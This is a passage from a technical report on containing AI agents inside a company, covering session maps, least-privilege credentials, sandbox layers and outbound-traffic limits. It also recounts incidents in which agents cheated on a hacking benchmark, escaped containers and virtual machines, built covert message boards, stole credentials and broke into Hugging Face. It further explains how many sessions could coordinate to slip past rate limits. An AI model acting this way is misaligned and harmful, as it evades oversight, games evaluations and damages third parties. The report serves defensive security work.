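The access table describes types of task. Contextual Awareness adds a live map of individual sessions, recording who started each one, its model version and permissions, which sub-agents it has started and which systems depend on its work. The technique also covers current threats and possible responses.

The map has to update quickly. If the company refreshed it every hour and every session lasted exactly 45 minutes, a quarter of the sessions, about 5,000 a day, would start and finish between updates and never appear on it. A better design registers each session when it starts and issues credentials only after registration. If registration took five seconds per session, it would add about 28 hours of waiting a day in total, which is negligible. However, no new session could start if the register broke down.

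Making the map accurate is harder. Siddik describes three incidents, disclosed by Anthropic, in which Anthropic's models worked in another company's hacking-challenge environment. The prompt described an offline simulation, but the environment had live internet access, and the models reached real organisations' systems. A map based on the prompt would have left out the most important connection, the one to the internet. Siddik recommends listing the agent's tools, credentials and ways out of the environment, then testing those ways out before the run.

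The map works against an agent that knows about it only if the agent cannot edit it, and at an AI company, agents may well write the software that produces the map. Even read access would show the agent which assets matter most and which have the weakest protection. The map does not help against disguised harm, because a session sabotaging its assigned repository appears exactly where it should. It does help with copies, because staff can see every session running the same model version and pause them together.

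A map that only people read can expose harm that has already happened, and linking it to an automatic rule means it can also limit the harm. The AI Security Institute's incident went unnoticed for three days, so noticing it earlier would have saved far more time than a faster shutdown. The clearest sign that the map has failed is network traffic or a credential in use that doesn't belong to any registered session.

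#### Dynamic Positioning

Moving an asset works against an intruder who has spent weeks learning a network, because what they learned goes out of date. But an agent needs its repository to work, so the company has to give it the new address after every move. The technique then fails all six questions. If the company moved the repository every hour and each running session lost one minute reconnecting, agents would lose a total of 250 hours a day for almost no protection. Moving an asset that the agent does not need could delay it a little, though refusing the connection would be more effective. If agents reach a supposedly hidden asset as quickly after a move as before it, the technique is not working.

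Splitting an asset is much more promising. The company could divide the key that unlocks its weights among five people so that any three can rebuild it. In the standard method, the key is one point on a randomly chosen curve, and each person receives another point. Any three of these points determine the curve and therefore the key. Two points fit every possible key equally well, so an agent holding two learns nothing about the key, even if it knows how the method works.

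Splitting the key gives no protection if the holders are sessions of the same model. The protection also ends when the weights are used, because a training job needs the complete weights and may be running code the agent wrote. Splitting would still impede theft elsewhere. Three people have to be available whenever the company needs the key, so they will be tempted to keep a complete copy somewhere convenient, and finding such a copy means the technique has failed.

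### Can conventional security hold a far more capable adversary?

Each "yes" in the table holds only if the agent cannot break the control. Researchers disagree about how long that will remain true as models improve.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025), hypothesize that reliable safeguards are feasible even against an AI far more intelligent than any human, because such a system would still face limits on computation, information and physical action. They build on *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), in which their RAND colleagues Geist and Moon set out a preliminary framework for identifying such limits. As Gruetzemacher summarizes the idea, defenders do not need to outsmart the system if they rely on physical and mathematical constraints that it cannot get around.

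Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate this with two people, Alice and Bob, who exchange messages while an AI called AIvan tries to read them. As AIvan becomes more capable, the defenders move their keys offline, block radio signals and adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, which combines each message with a truly random key of the same length that they never reuse. Without the key, every message of that length is equally possible, so extra computing power doesn't help AIvan. Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that perfect containment may be impossible. They want each layer to increase the time and effort an attack takes and to make detection more likely.

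An agent could get round such defences by persuading people to help it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that persuasion can fail, and that it is less likely to succeed when several people must agree. Suppose an agent had a one in five chance of talking any one employee into approving a dangerous action. If three employees had to approve it and each decided independently, the agent would succeed once in 125 attempts. Over a hundred attempts, it would still have a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. But if employees reported half of the failed attempts and the company stopped the agent after the first report, its overall chance of success would be about 1.6%. Most of that protection comes from the reports, and it weakens if many sessions of the agent try at once.

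*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that confinement cannot be relied on. It says companies will not keep a powerful AI confined, because an AI with more access earns more money. It also says confinement would fail even if companies tried it, because an AI must be able to affect the world to be useful, and any channel that lets it do useful work also lets it do harm. For example, if the AI can speak only to Alice, and she builds inventions she does not fully understand, the AI can act on the world through her.

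Yudkowsky once played a confined AI in a private chat and won a $20 bet by persuading the person guarding it to let it out. This is weak evidence about machines, and *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND paper, notes that the guards in such games sometimes won. The argument about useful channels does not depend on the game. Yudkowsky does not dismiss security engineering as a way of thinking, and in *AI safety mindset* he compares AI safety with computer security because both must withstand an intelligent search for flaws.

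The commentary also objects that human attackers have already beaten several of RAND's safeguards. The Stuxnet malware, for example, reached computers with no network connection, and encryption fails if someone tricks the person holding the key. *10 quick takes about AGI* challenges the appeal to computational limits. Results in complexity theory usually concern methods that solve every case of a problem, so a particular case may still have a shortcut. This is a serious objection to relying on a problem merely because it is hard in general, but it does not affect the one-time pad, whose secrecy does not depend on any problem being hard.

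An older paper, *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, reaches the opposite conclusion from RAND's. It argues from the limits of computing that total containment is impossible in principle, because it would require predicting what an arbitrarily complex program will do. But many practical controls do not need such a prediction. For example, removing a network cable cuts a machine off from the network whatever program it is running, provided there is no other route. *Guillotine* (2025) takes a position between the two papers. It borrows familiar methods of isolating programs, but proposes designing the isolation software and hardware together because an AI might study both for weaknesses.

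For a company containing its own agent, the main weakness in RAND's example is that AIvan is an outsider. The one-time pad would be no use if AIvan worked for Bob and wrote his messages. Limits on computation and information can protect a key that the agent never needs, but they don't help anyone distinguish an honest bug fix from sabotage. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is therefore strongest on the disguise question, where both Realignment and splitting fail. It is weaker when people can check the agent's output. An engineer can read a ten-line change to a failing test, though not always well enough to find a clever flaw. A new training method that nobody at the company understands is much closer to Alice's inventions.

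The two sides also differ over what should happen once AI becomes far more capable than people. *Option control* examines the hypothesis that only a superintelligent agent could stop another from gaining decisive power. If that is true, conventional controls will eventually stop being enough, however well they work on today's agents. The commentary quotes RAND's answer, which is to evaluate security "repeatedly and thoroughly", and replies that achieving this may take years. A company that deploys a new model every few months cannot wait that long. Before giving each new model the old one's access, it would have to ask the six questions about its controls again, starting with every "yes" that depends on the agent being unable to break something.

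## Restricting the agent's privileges

An agent cannot misuse a permission that it does not have and cannot obtain. NIST's Privilege Restriction technique builds on this idea, which security engineers call least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. The paper argues that this mainly limits the damage from accidents and errors. Least privilege also shortens investigations, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege.

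An engineer usually launches a coding agent from a terminal, and it runs under the engineer's account, with access to the engineer's files, saved keys and internal services. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning permissions a program has because of where it runs, rather than because anyone granted them for the task. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from late 2026 in which a defence contractor connected a personal coding agent with administrator credentials to the Pentagon's unclassified network. The agent ran there for two months and sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website.

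The access an agent inherits from a person is often more than even that person needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's finding that accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. People leave most of their excess access unused, so nobody notices or revokes it, but an agent might try all of it in an afternoon.

The company cannot rely on the agent to choose the weakest tool that will do the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* also cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) found that an agent built on GPT-5.1 used a command line in four of ten runs that required only reading and writing files. Goel's study assumes a well-meaning agent. A misaligned one would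 have more reason to choose the powerful tool, so the limits have to come from outside the agent.

### Six mechanisms

#### A separate identity for each session

Saltzer and Schroeder call whatever receives permissions a principal, and treat it as the unit of accountability. If an agent works under an engineer's login, the logs cannot show whether the engineer or one of their 40 daily agent sessions deleted a file. The example company should therefore give every session its own identity, linked to the task, the model version and the person who started it. Sub-agents need their own identities too.

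Giving each session its own identity suits every kind of agent, because the other mechanisms depend on identifying which session made a request. That identity should never have more permissions than the person using the agent. Goel describes company-wide assistants that run on one powerful account, so an employee can ask the assistant for code they don't have permission to open. An "on-behalf-of" token fixes this by limiting the assistant to the user's own permissions. Coding agents need further restrictions, because a senior engineer's permissions may cover most of the company.

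#### Credentials that expire with the task

A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that an agent's needs become known only when someone gives it a task. In GitLab, a code-hosting service, an agent asked to comment on issue 745 needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. A trusted service can read the task, give the agent a credential for those permissions, and cancel the credential when the session ends.

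Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested how well a program can predict which permissions a task needs from its description. The data set contained 600 task descriptions from an invented company, each labelled with the permissions it needed out of a possible 15. Noyan gave the riskiest permissions a weight of three and the medium-risk ones a weight of two. Compared with granting every permission, limiting each department to its usual permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted total. Adding a small language model that predicted each task's needs raised the reduction to 84.4%.

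The small model also withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks, and the 84.4% figure includes those mistakes as reductions in risk. At that rate, the model would obstruct 4,200 sessions a day at the example company. A larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, obstructed only 11% of tasks but granted more unnecessary permissions. No setting of either model met the standard Noyan had set beforehand for real use.

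Per-task credentials suit short, well-defined jobs, such as fixing a failing test, where the ticket already names the repository. A classifier sets the permissions based on the task description, so a person or a trusted system should write that description. Noyan warns that the classifier will grant too much access if somebody manipulates the text it reads.

It is safer to issue credentials for a few minutes at a time, renew them while the session runs and cancel them at the end than to make every credential last four hours so that long sessions never fail. After the average 45-minute session, a four-hour credential would still work for another three and a quarter hours.

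#### Permissions that vary with the task, data and time

The same action can be right for one task and wrong for another. *SkillScope* (2026) gives the example of an add-on that collects details of the user's machine and sends a report to a fixed address. One user may have asked for that, while another wanted only a code review. A permission attached only to the add-on would either allow the action in both cases or block it in both.

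*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides least privilege into five levels. The right-hand column applies them to the example company's agent.

| Level | What the rule limits | For the agent fixing a failing test |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the agent can see | An editor, a compiler and a test runner |
| Invocation | Whether this step needs the tool | It can propose a change only after running the tests |
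| Argument | Which object, recipient, path or amount | One repository and at most four GPU-hours |
| Data | How much information comes back | Test results without any customer details |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | A sub-agent that searches the code cannot change it |

Time-based rules suit work that occasionally needs unusual access. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) follows the model of sudo, a Unix command that lets an ordinary user run a particular job as an administrator. An agent repairing a service during an outage could receive extra permissions for an hour and then lose them automatically, so nobody has to remember to withdraw them.

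#### A broker that holds the secrets

Programs often receive keys through environment variables, which are settings that any command in the session can read. In Goel's experiment, an unprotected agent reached secrets this way in all ten runs. A broker instead keeps the keys in a separate service. The agent sends the broker a request, such as proposing a change to a repository, and the broker checks the session's identity, adds the key and forwards the request, so the agent never has a key to copy.

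This is especially useful for outside services that issue only one long-lived key. It would also have blocked the upload in Anthropic's Cowork case if the broker had replaced the attacker's key with the user's own. In a larger attack, on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, thieves went through an internal AI tool, stole a token that let them deploy software, and reached the service that signs transactions, according to Hegelich and colleagues. The section "Separating the agent's environment and limiting what leaves it" covers the OpenAI incident, which also involved a shared credential, along with network boundaries.

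The broker hides the key from the agent but will still carry out any request the key allows, so it needs rules about which requests to accept. Secrets can also reach the agent through logs. Goel gives the example of a failed build that prints keys in its error log, which the broker or the build system has to remove before the agent reads it. Because the broker holds every key, it is also a critical asset, and no agent should be able to change its code without review.

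#### A policy engine

A policy engine checks each action against written rules before the agent can take it. Charnock and colleagues describe Google's version, which allows the action, blocks it or asks the user to confirm. For the failing-test agent, the rules might allow edits to the assigned repository, block changes to the build system's permissions and refer any new software dependency to an engineer.

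Under two more of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, the engine must check every access and should refuse anything that no rule permits. They favored listing permitted actions because a mistake in such a list usually causes a refusal, which someone soon reports, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions allows an action that should have been refused and may go unnoticed.

Checking an agent's actions against fixed rules can be much faster than asking another model to judge them. Hegelich and colleagues compared the two on 120 attacks and 120 ordinary coding actions. Their rule-based guard blocked about 94% of attacks it had not been adjusted for, with no false alarms, and typically took 31.5 microseconds per decision. A small language model acting as judge took 142 milliseconds. It blocked every attack, but only because it refused nearly everything, including 98.3% of the ordinary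 actions. At 200 tool calls per session, the judge would add 158 hours of waiting a day across the example company, and the rules would add about two minutes. The comparison favors the rules because the team tested its own guard against a weak judge, but that does not explain such a large difference in speed.

A policy engine works well for frequent actions that a rule can allow or deny, but poorly if its rules check only command names. For example, the Unix program *find* searches for files, but one of its options runs other programs, so a rule that permits *find* may let the agent run any program. The engine has to control which files a process opens and which connections it makes, regardless of the command.

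#### A second person's approval

Some actions are too damaging for a rule or one person to authorize alone. Saltzer and Schroeder compare requiring more than one approval to a bank's safe-deposit box, which needs two keys. If different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the box.

The example company could require a second person's approval to delete backups, send weights outside the company, or change who may approve such actions. The approver should not be the engineer who started the session, and certainly not another session of the same model. The system should show the approver the exact command instead of the agent's description of it, and the approval should be valid only for that command. Otherwise the agent could get approval for one action and perform another.

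This kind of approval suits rare, irreversible acts. If one session in 1,000 needed it, there would be 20 requests a day, few enough for people to read properly. If one session in ten needed it, there would be 2,000, which is too many to read properly, and the approvals would also take up working time, as covered in "Counting the productivity cost and choosing a set of controls".

### Measuring exposure in repository-hours

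A simple measure of a credential's exposure is the number of repositories it opens multiplied by the hours it remains valid. Suppose an engineer at the example company gives an agent a standing credential for all 50 repositories that lasts 90 days:

50 repositories × 90 days × 24 hours = 108,000 repository-hours

A credential for one repository that lasts for an average session gives a very different figure:

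1 repository × 0.75 hours = 0.75 repository-hours

The second credential has 144,000 times less exposure because it gives access to 50 times fewer repositories and its lifetime is 2,880 times shorter.

The larger factor matters most against a thief who copies the credential and uses it later. It matters less against a misaligned model, because the company gives the model's next session a new credential. With 625 sessions running at any moment, an average of 12.5 would be working in each repository if tasks were spread evenly. No single session could reach all 50 repositories, but the model as a whole would have access to all of them all day. To exploit this, sessions would have to act on a common aim or find a way to coordinate, which is harder than using one broad credential.

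The measure also counts all repositories equally, and the one repository may hold the training code. A flaw planted there could affect every later model, while 50 repositories of internal web pages might contain nothing worth sabotaging. Weighting repositories by importance, as Noyan weights permissions, helps rank them. But even if the training code counted 100 times as much as an ordinary repository, the session's score would be only 75, and the flaw might take a minute to write.

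The figure also doesn't distinguish between reading code, proposing a change and merging one, and it excludes anything that happens after the credential expires. A script that the agent wrote during its 45 minutes of access can keep running for months with the build system's permissions. Repository-hours are useful for finding careless grants and comparing credentials of the same kind, but an engineer still needs the access table to judge what the agent could do with its remaining access.

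### Where least privilege becomes difficult

#### Open-ended research

An agent asked to find out why a training run became unstable may need logs, old experiments, several repositories and a few test runs. Neither the engineer nor the agent knows at the start which of these it will need. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the same problem with follow-up tasks. Starting the agent afresh with new permissions is secure but discards what it has learned. If the agent keeps its memory, the new permissions must be worked out from text that may include untrusted material.

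The company can instead divide the work according to the damage each part could do. The investigating session might receive read-only access to ten relevant repositories for eight hours, with no way to send data out. That is 80 repository-hours, over 100 times the exposure of the failing-test agent, but the session can't change anything. Once the agent has a diagnosis, a new session receives permission to change only the repository that needs fixing. This protects code from tampering better than it protects secrets, because the first session can still read all ten repositories.

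#### Harmless permissions that combine

As the package mirror showed, an agent that can both read private code and request public packages can leak the code, though either permission alone is harmless. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that reviewing permissions one at a time misses such risks.

Banning dangerous pairs of permissions in advance can also block legitimate work, because many jobs need both permissions without ever using them together in a harmful way. Noyan found that such bans added no measurable benefit on top of the task classifier. With the classifier bypassed, the bans reduced exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments, but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

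The alternative is to track what a session has already done. Hegelich and colleagues built 12 attacks of five steps each, in which each step looked acceptable on its own. An idealised policy that checked each action separately missed four. A crude rule that locked down sessions after contact with tainted data blocked 10 of 12 ordinary workflows. Their own system labels data by both trustworthiness and sensitivity, and keeps the labels attached when agents share files. It stopped all 12 attacks and blocked none of the ordinary workflows. The test was small and the designers wrote the attacks themselves, but the result supports keeping a history of each session.

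#### Agents that delegate

An agent that starts sub-agents can pass on its access, and each sub-agent can do the same. Hegelich and colleagues use tokens that can only become narrower, based on a design called macaroons. The issuing service has a secret key *K* and a one-way function *H*, whose output does not reveal its inputs. It computes a code for the original token, and anyone passing the token on can add a restriction:

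- original code: *c₀* = *H*(*K*, task)
- after adding "read only": *c₁* = *H*(*c₀*, "read only")
- after adding "this folder only": *c₂* = *H*(*c₁*, "this folder only")

The sub-agent receives the list of restrictions and *c₂*. It cannot compute *c₁* from *c₂*, so it cannot remove a restriction, and the issuing service can check the chain by recomputing it from *K*. This guarantees that a sub-agent never receives more privileges than its parent had. The parent can still pass on its privileges without adding restrictions, so the service that starts sub-agents should add them itself.

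Some delegation involves no token. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* describes agents that cannot open sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out in 1975 that to find out whether a user could ever read a file, one must check whether the user is allowed to change the file's permissions, then whether the user can change who is allowed to do that, and so on. An agent that maintains the company's permission files therefore has, in effect, every permission those files can grant.

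#### Requests that become routine

Having the agent ask a person for more access is a reasonable answer to the other difficulties, but only while people read the requests. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a vendor whose users approved 93% of their coding agent's permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been sensible, so the figure does not prove carelessness. But a person who has approved the last 50 requests expects the next one to be fine, and a misaligned agent could make many harmless requests before a harmful one.

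If engineers approve the same request every day, the company should either add it to the standard permissions for that task or find another way to do the work. They then see fewer requests, and a larger share of those are unusual. The standard permissions will grow, so each addition should expire unless someone renews it.

### Why the technique transfers, and what it leaves open

Privilege Restriction does well on the six screening questions because it was meant for people and programs with valid access. Knowing the rules does not give the agent a missing credential. The limits apply to every new session, whether or not the agent remembers earlier ones. Automatic refusals come before the action, however fast the agent works. The technique is partly vulnerable to multiple copies of the agent, as the 625 simultaneous sessions show.

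Ross and colleagues list three approaches to restricting privileges: trust-based privilege management, attribute-based usage restriction and dynamic privileges. The first transfers poorly to AI agents. Companies commonly give employees more access as they prove reliable, but a misaligned agent could behave well for months to earn the same treatment, and the model that replaced it would have no record of its own. It is safer to set an agent's privileges by its task and the assets involved than by its past conduct.

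Restricting privileges fails the disguise question entirely, because inserting a hidden flaw requires exactly the same permission as making an honest repair. Tighter rules can remove access to the other 49 repositories, the spare keys and the unused tools, but the agent fixing the failing test must still be able to change the training code. Somebody therefore has to judge the change itself, as discussed in "Checking the agent's work before relying on it".

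### Signs of failure in permission records

Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside evaluators examine how a company configures its agents' permissions, what the agents can actually reach, and how people request, approve and review increases in those permissions. They knew of no outside assessment that had done this. The company's own engineers can use the same records.

| What the records show | What has probably gone wrong |
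|---|---|
| A credential in use after its session ended, or from another machine | Someone or something copied it, or cancellation failed |
| Two sessions using one identity | The logs can no longer attribute actions |
| Extra access from an outage still active a week later | Nobody set an end time |
| Approvals that take two seconds, or a reviewer who never refuses | People have stopped reading the requests |
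| A sub-agent with the same permissions as its parent | The service that starts sub-agents adds no restrictions |
| A permission change with no matching request | An agent or employee can edit the rules directly |
| Repeated refusals for assets unrelated to the task | The agent is confused, or is testing the limits |

A credential that is still active after its session ends must be canceled immediately, and "Stopping the agent and restoring trusted systems" explains how to do this in an emergency. Most of the other signs build up slowly. The monthly check for unused functions under Realignment can also cover unused permissions, though an unused permission may still be necessary. For example, an agent that restores backups may need its access only once a year.

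The company can also test a new rule before enforcing it. Noyan's design includes a mode that records what it would have blocked without blocking anything. A week in that mode would show the example company whether a rule would obstruct 4,200 sessions a day, before its engineers began looking for ways around it.

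## Separating the agent's environment and limiting what leaves it

A rule that denies an agent access to a file works only while the software enforcing it has no flaw the agent can exploit. NIST's Segmentation technique adds another obstacle by putting important systems where the agent's machine has no route to them.

An agent needs one boundary around the program it runs in, to stop it from taking over the underlying computer, and another around the network, to stop data from leaving. The best-documented failure so far, at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, was mainly of the network boundary.

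### Five layers of isolation

*Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020) describes a sandbox as a controlled and restricted environment for running code. Engineers can build one at several levels of a computer system. In the table below, the kernel is the core of an operating system, which controls files, memory and network connections. A hypervisor is the program that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones.

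| Layer | How it separates the agent | What it trusts | What its failure exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The operating system limits which files and connections a program may use | The kernel and the list of rules | The user's other files, keys and programs |
| Container | The program gets its own view of files, processes and network, on a shared kernel | The shared kernel and the container software | The machine and every other container on it |
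| Small virtual machine | The program gets its own kernel and a few simulated devices | The hypervisor and those devices | The physical machine and its other virtual machines |
| Separate network | Firewalls outside the machine block connections | The firewall settings and every service that both sides can reach | Systems on the other side |
| Separate hardware | The agent's work has its own physical machines | The management tools, the firmware and any remaining link | Whatever that link reaches |

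Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, restricts the agent's process on engineers' own computers. It lets the agent read files but write only inside its workspace, and it blocks network connections by default. Anthropic found that this cut permission prompts by 84%, so a boundary can speed up work as well as slow it down. Its weakness is that the agent still shares a kernel with everything else on the computer. A speaker at the 2013 Black Hat security conference warned that code in this kind of sandbox can exploit almost any kernel vulnerability.

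The restrictions also have to start before the agent's program reads anything. Outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's files run commands before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for that agreement before processing anything in the project. An agent that can write to a repository could plant the same kind of file for the next engineer who opens the repository.

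Containers share a kernel too. A container specialist wrote in iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* that "containers don't contain", because kernels have vulnerabilities. Anthropic runs code for its chat product in gVisor, which puts a substitute kernel between the program and the real one, so an agent has to get past the substitute first.

A virtual machine gives the agent its own kernel, so exploiting a kernel flaw gives it control of only the virtual machine. But the hypervisor and its simulated devices can also have flaws. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a researcher at the security firm Trail of Bits who expected OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber to escape a virtual machine. The researcher said that how often it escaped, and how, "removed all doubt", and concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough and that even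 running one with a display gives the agent more to attack. Small virtual machines leave out displays and most other devices, so they should be harder to escape, though the quoted test concerned ordinary ones.

Isolation is also more robust when it is enforced outside the agent's environment. Of the six isolation mechanisms in Anthropic's Cowork product, only the two that run outside the virtual machine would still work if the agent took full control inside it. But isolation also prevented companies' security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine. To address this, Anthropic currently lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, which is slower than live monitoring.

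The number of sessions on each machine determines how much a failure exposes. Suppose the example company runs its 625 simultaneous sessions on 25 physical machines, with 25 sessions on each. An agent that escaped from its container could interfere with the 24 other sessions on its machine and use their credentials. Giving every session its own hardware would prevent that, but would take 625 machines. Giving separate hardware only to the riskiest 2% of sessions, such as tests of hacking ability, would take about 13 machines for those sessions. "Counting the productivity cost and choosing a set of controls" gives measured overheads for the lighter layers.

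### Controlling what leaves

#### Default denial

The safest starting point is to block every outbound connection and then permit the few that the work requires. Services that engineers regard as basic infrastructure tend to stay open anyway. One is DNS, which looks up the numerical address behind a name such as a website's. A lookup can carry a short message in the name itself, and the reply can carry one back. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, reports that in September OpenAI paused training runs of its latest internal model after catching an agent using DNS to reach a remote chatbot. The example company could avoid this by giving its agents a lookup service that answers lookups only for a fixed list of internal names and never forwards them to another server.

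#### Approved destinations

Approving an address permits everything that anyone can do there, as the Cowork upload showed. After that attack, Anthropic added a checkpoint that inspects traffic to its own service and allows only requests with the session's own token, so an attacker's key no longer works. The checkpoint also blocks requests for the service to fetch something from elsewhere, because approving a destination that will fetch any address in effect approves the whole internet.

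Some products now combine a list of permitted destinations with a broker that holds the secrets. The software developer Simon Willison describes one such product, a hosted service called Deno Sandbox. The customer lists the permitted addresses for each secret, and a proxy outside the sandbox adds the real secret to requests for those addresses.

#### Package mirrors

The example company's package mirror connects to both sides of the boundary because it fetches missing packages on request. The alternative is to separate fetching from serving. A machine that agents cannot contact downloads approved packages and copies them into a store that agents can read but not change.

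New packages then take longer to arrive. If 5% of the example company's sessions need a missing package, and the fetching machine runs every 15 minutes, those 1,000 sessions a day each wait 7.5 minutes on average. The waits total 125 hours a day, or 0.8% of all agent work, in addition to the approval time counted under Realignment.

#### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how fast data can leave. The time an agent needs is the amount of data divided by the permitted rate:

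1 terabyte ÷ 100 kilobytes per second = 10,000,000 seconds, or about 116 days

100 megabytes ÷ 100 kilobytes per second = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes

| What leaves | Size | Time at 100 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| A password or signing key | 1 kilobyte | A hundredth of a second |
| A private test archive that OpenAI's agents took in July | 16 megabytes | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| A set of research notes | 100 megabytes | 17 minutes |
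| Another private file from the same incident | 731 megabytes | 2 hours |
| A model's weights | 1 terabyte | 116 days |

The limit therefore protects only large assets. It would not stop a credential, which fits on one line, or the company's most valuable research idea, which might fit on a page, from leaving.

Even for weights, the figure of 116 days assumes one channel. If the limit applied to each session separately, 625 simultaneous sessions could together send 62.5 megabytes a second, and the full terabyte in under four and a half hours. No single session would look unusual, because each would send under 300 megabytes in its 45 minutes. The sessions, all running the same model, would have to coordinate, but the OpenAI incident shows that agents can find ways to do so.

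The limit should therefore cover all agents and all channels together. A total of 100 kilobytes a second allows 8.64 gigabytes a day, or an average of 432 kilobytes for each of the 20,000 sessions. This would not hinder most coding sessions, because they send their work to an internal repository and have no reason to send anything outside. Downloads need not count towards the limit. An agent could also shrink the weights before sending them by storing each number with a quarter of the usual precision, which would reduce the time needed from 116 days to 29, with some loss of quality.

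What the limit buys is time, which is worth something only if somebody notices the transfer before it ends.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI ran training and evaluation tasks in containers, a fresh one for each run. Agents that needed software packages got them from Artifactory, a commercial package server that OpenAI hosted internally as a mirror. Many workloads shared one credential for this server, and that credential let them write files as well as read them. The account below comes mainly from a technical report OpenAI published later.

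The first file that agents are known to have written to the package server dates from 20 April. On 8 May, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on documents it could not reach. It tried to make the server contact the internet on its behalf, failed, and left a file behind. On 12 May, another agent, which was missing a protein database file, left a note that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May, other agents found such notes and began adding their own. The notes grew into a message board that connected runs OpenAI had meant to keep apart. The agents needed only the shared credential and a place to write, and did not have to exploit any software flaw.

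On 26 May, agents exploited a flaw in the server and got onto the internet, partly by using information from the board. An OpenAI team saw some of this at around the same time. The same day, other agents misused a separate shared service, a web cache that let some tasks fetch pages under central controls. They used it to publish to Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data sets, with access tokens that users had left publicly exposed.

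A month later, agents working on the hacking benchmark ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package server. An alert on 27 June led responders to the message board, but they let the evaluation continue (a decision discussed in "Stopping the agent and restoring trusted systems"). On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the server and took it down, and the responders then found the intrusion. They rebuilt the server, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the paths that the agents had exploited. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July.

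By 8 July, agents had regained internet access through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same product. They also rebuilt the message board, this time by writing messages in folder names. Some of the agents ran on a research model whose training had overlapped with the first board, which is relevant to the section "Resetting what the agent can keep between sessions".

On 9 July two agents separately took control of the virtual machine hosting their containers. One then tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent went through the package server instead.

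The agents were trying to cheat on the benchmark and had inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to it. Many of them had tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been answered correctly by any model, and such tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the board. Between 10 and 13 July, agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production workers, gain administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and download four private code repositories. They posted stolen credentials on the board so that one run could use access that another had obtained. Fortune (2026) quotes Hugging Face's count of "tens of thousands of automated actions".

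Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its own data. On 19 July an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems started an investigation, which on 20 July connected OpenAI's models to the break-in. That was 91 days after the first file and 55 days after agents first reached the internet through the package server. In those 55 days, a channel limited to 100 kilobytes a second could have carried 475 gigabytes, nearly half of the example company's weights.

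#### Which boundary failed

| Boundary | What should have happened | What happened | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between a run and its host | The container confines the run | Two agents took over the surrounding virtual machine | High-risk code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines |
| Between a run and the internet | Agents get packages and nothing else | The package server made outside connections for them | It removed the server from this environment and restricts outbound traffic at two independent layers |
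| Between one run and another | Each run works alone | Shared storage carried messages, tools and stolen credentials | It is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services |
| Between users of the package server | Each workload only installs software | One credential let many workloads write, and gave agents a first step to administrator access | It removed the shared credential from new workloads |

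The decisive failure was in the controls between the runs and the internet. On 26 May, agents got out without escaping from a container, so even a perfect container would not have stopped them. On 9 July, the containers did fail, but the firewall still blocked the direct connection. The package server provided a way past the firewall because the firewall was configured to trust it.

The lack of separation between runs made this worse, because an agent that found a way out in one run could tell agents in hundreds of others. The effect outlasted the attack on Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in readable parts of the server's storage, and used it to regain administrator access without having to break in again.

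Anthropic concluded from experience with its own products that the weakest layer is usually the one a company builds for itself. The OpenAI incident shows that widely used commercial products can be weak too, since agents found several unknown flaws in the package server Artifactory within weeks. A better rule might be that the weakest layer is whichever one nobody designed as a security boundary, such as a package server, which is built to make installing software convenient.

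On 20 July, OpenAI immediately required all workloads in the environment to run in small virtual machines, initially denied all outbound access, and blocked the package server before removing it. The permanent design has firewalls at the sandbox and around the wider cluster, and adds controls to stop a workload or a hijacked service from changing its own network boundary. OpenAI bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, even indirectly, except through a cached internet service for work that needs one.

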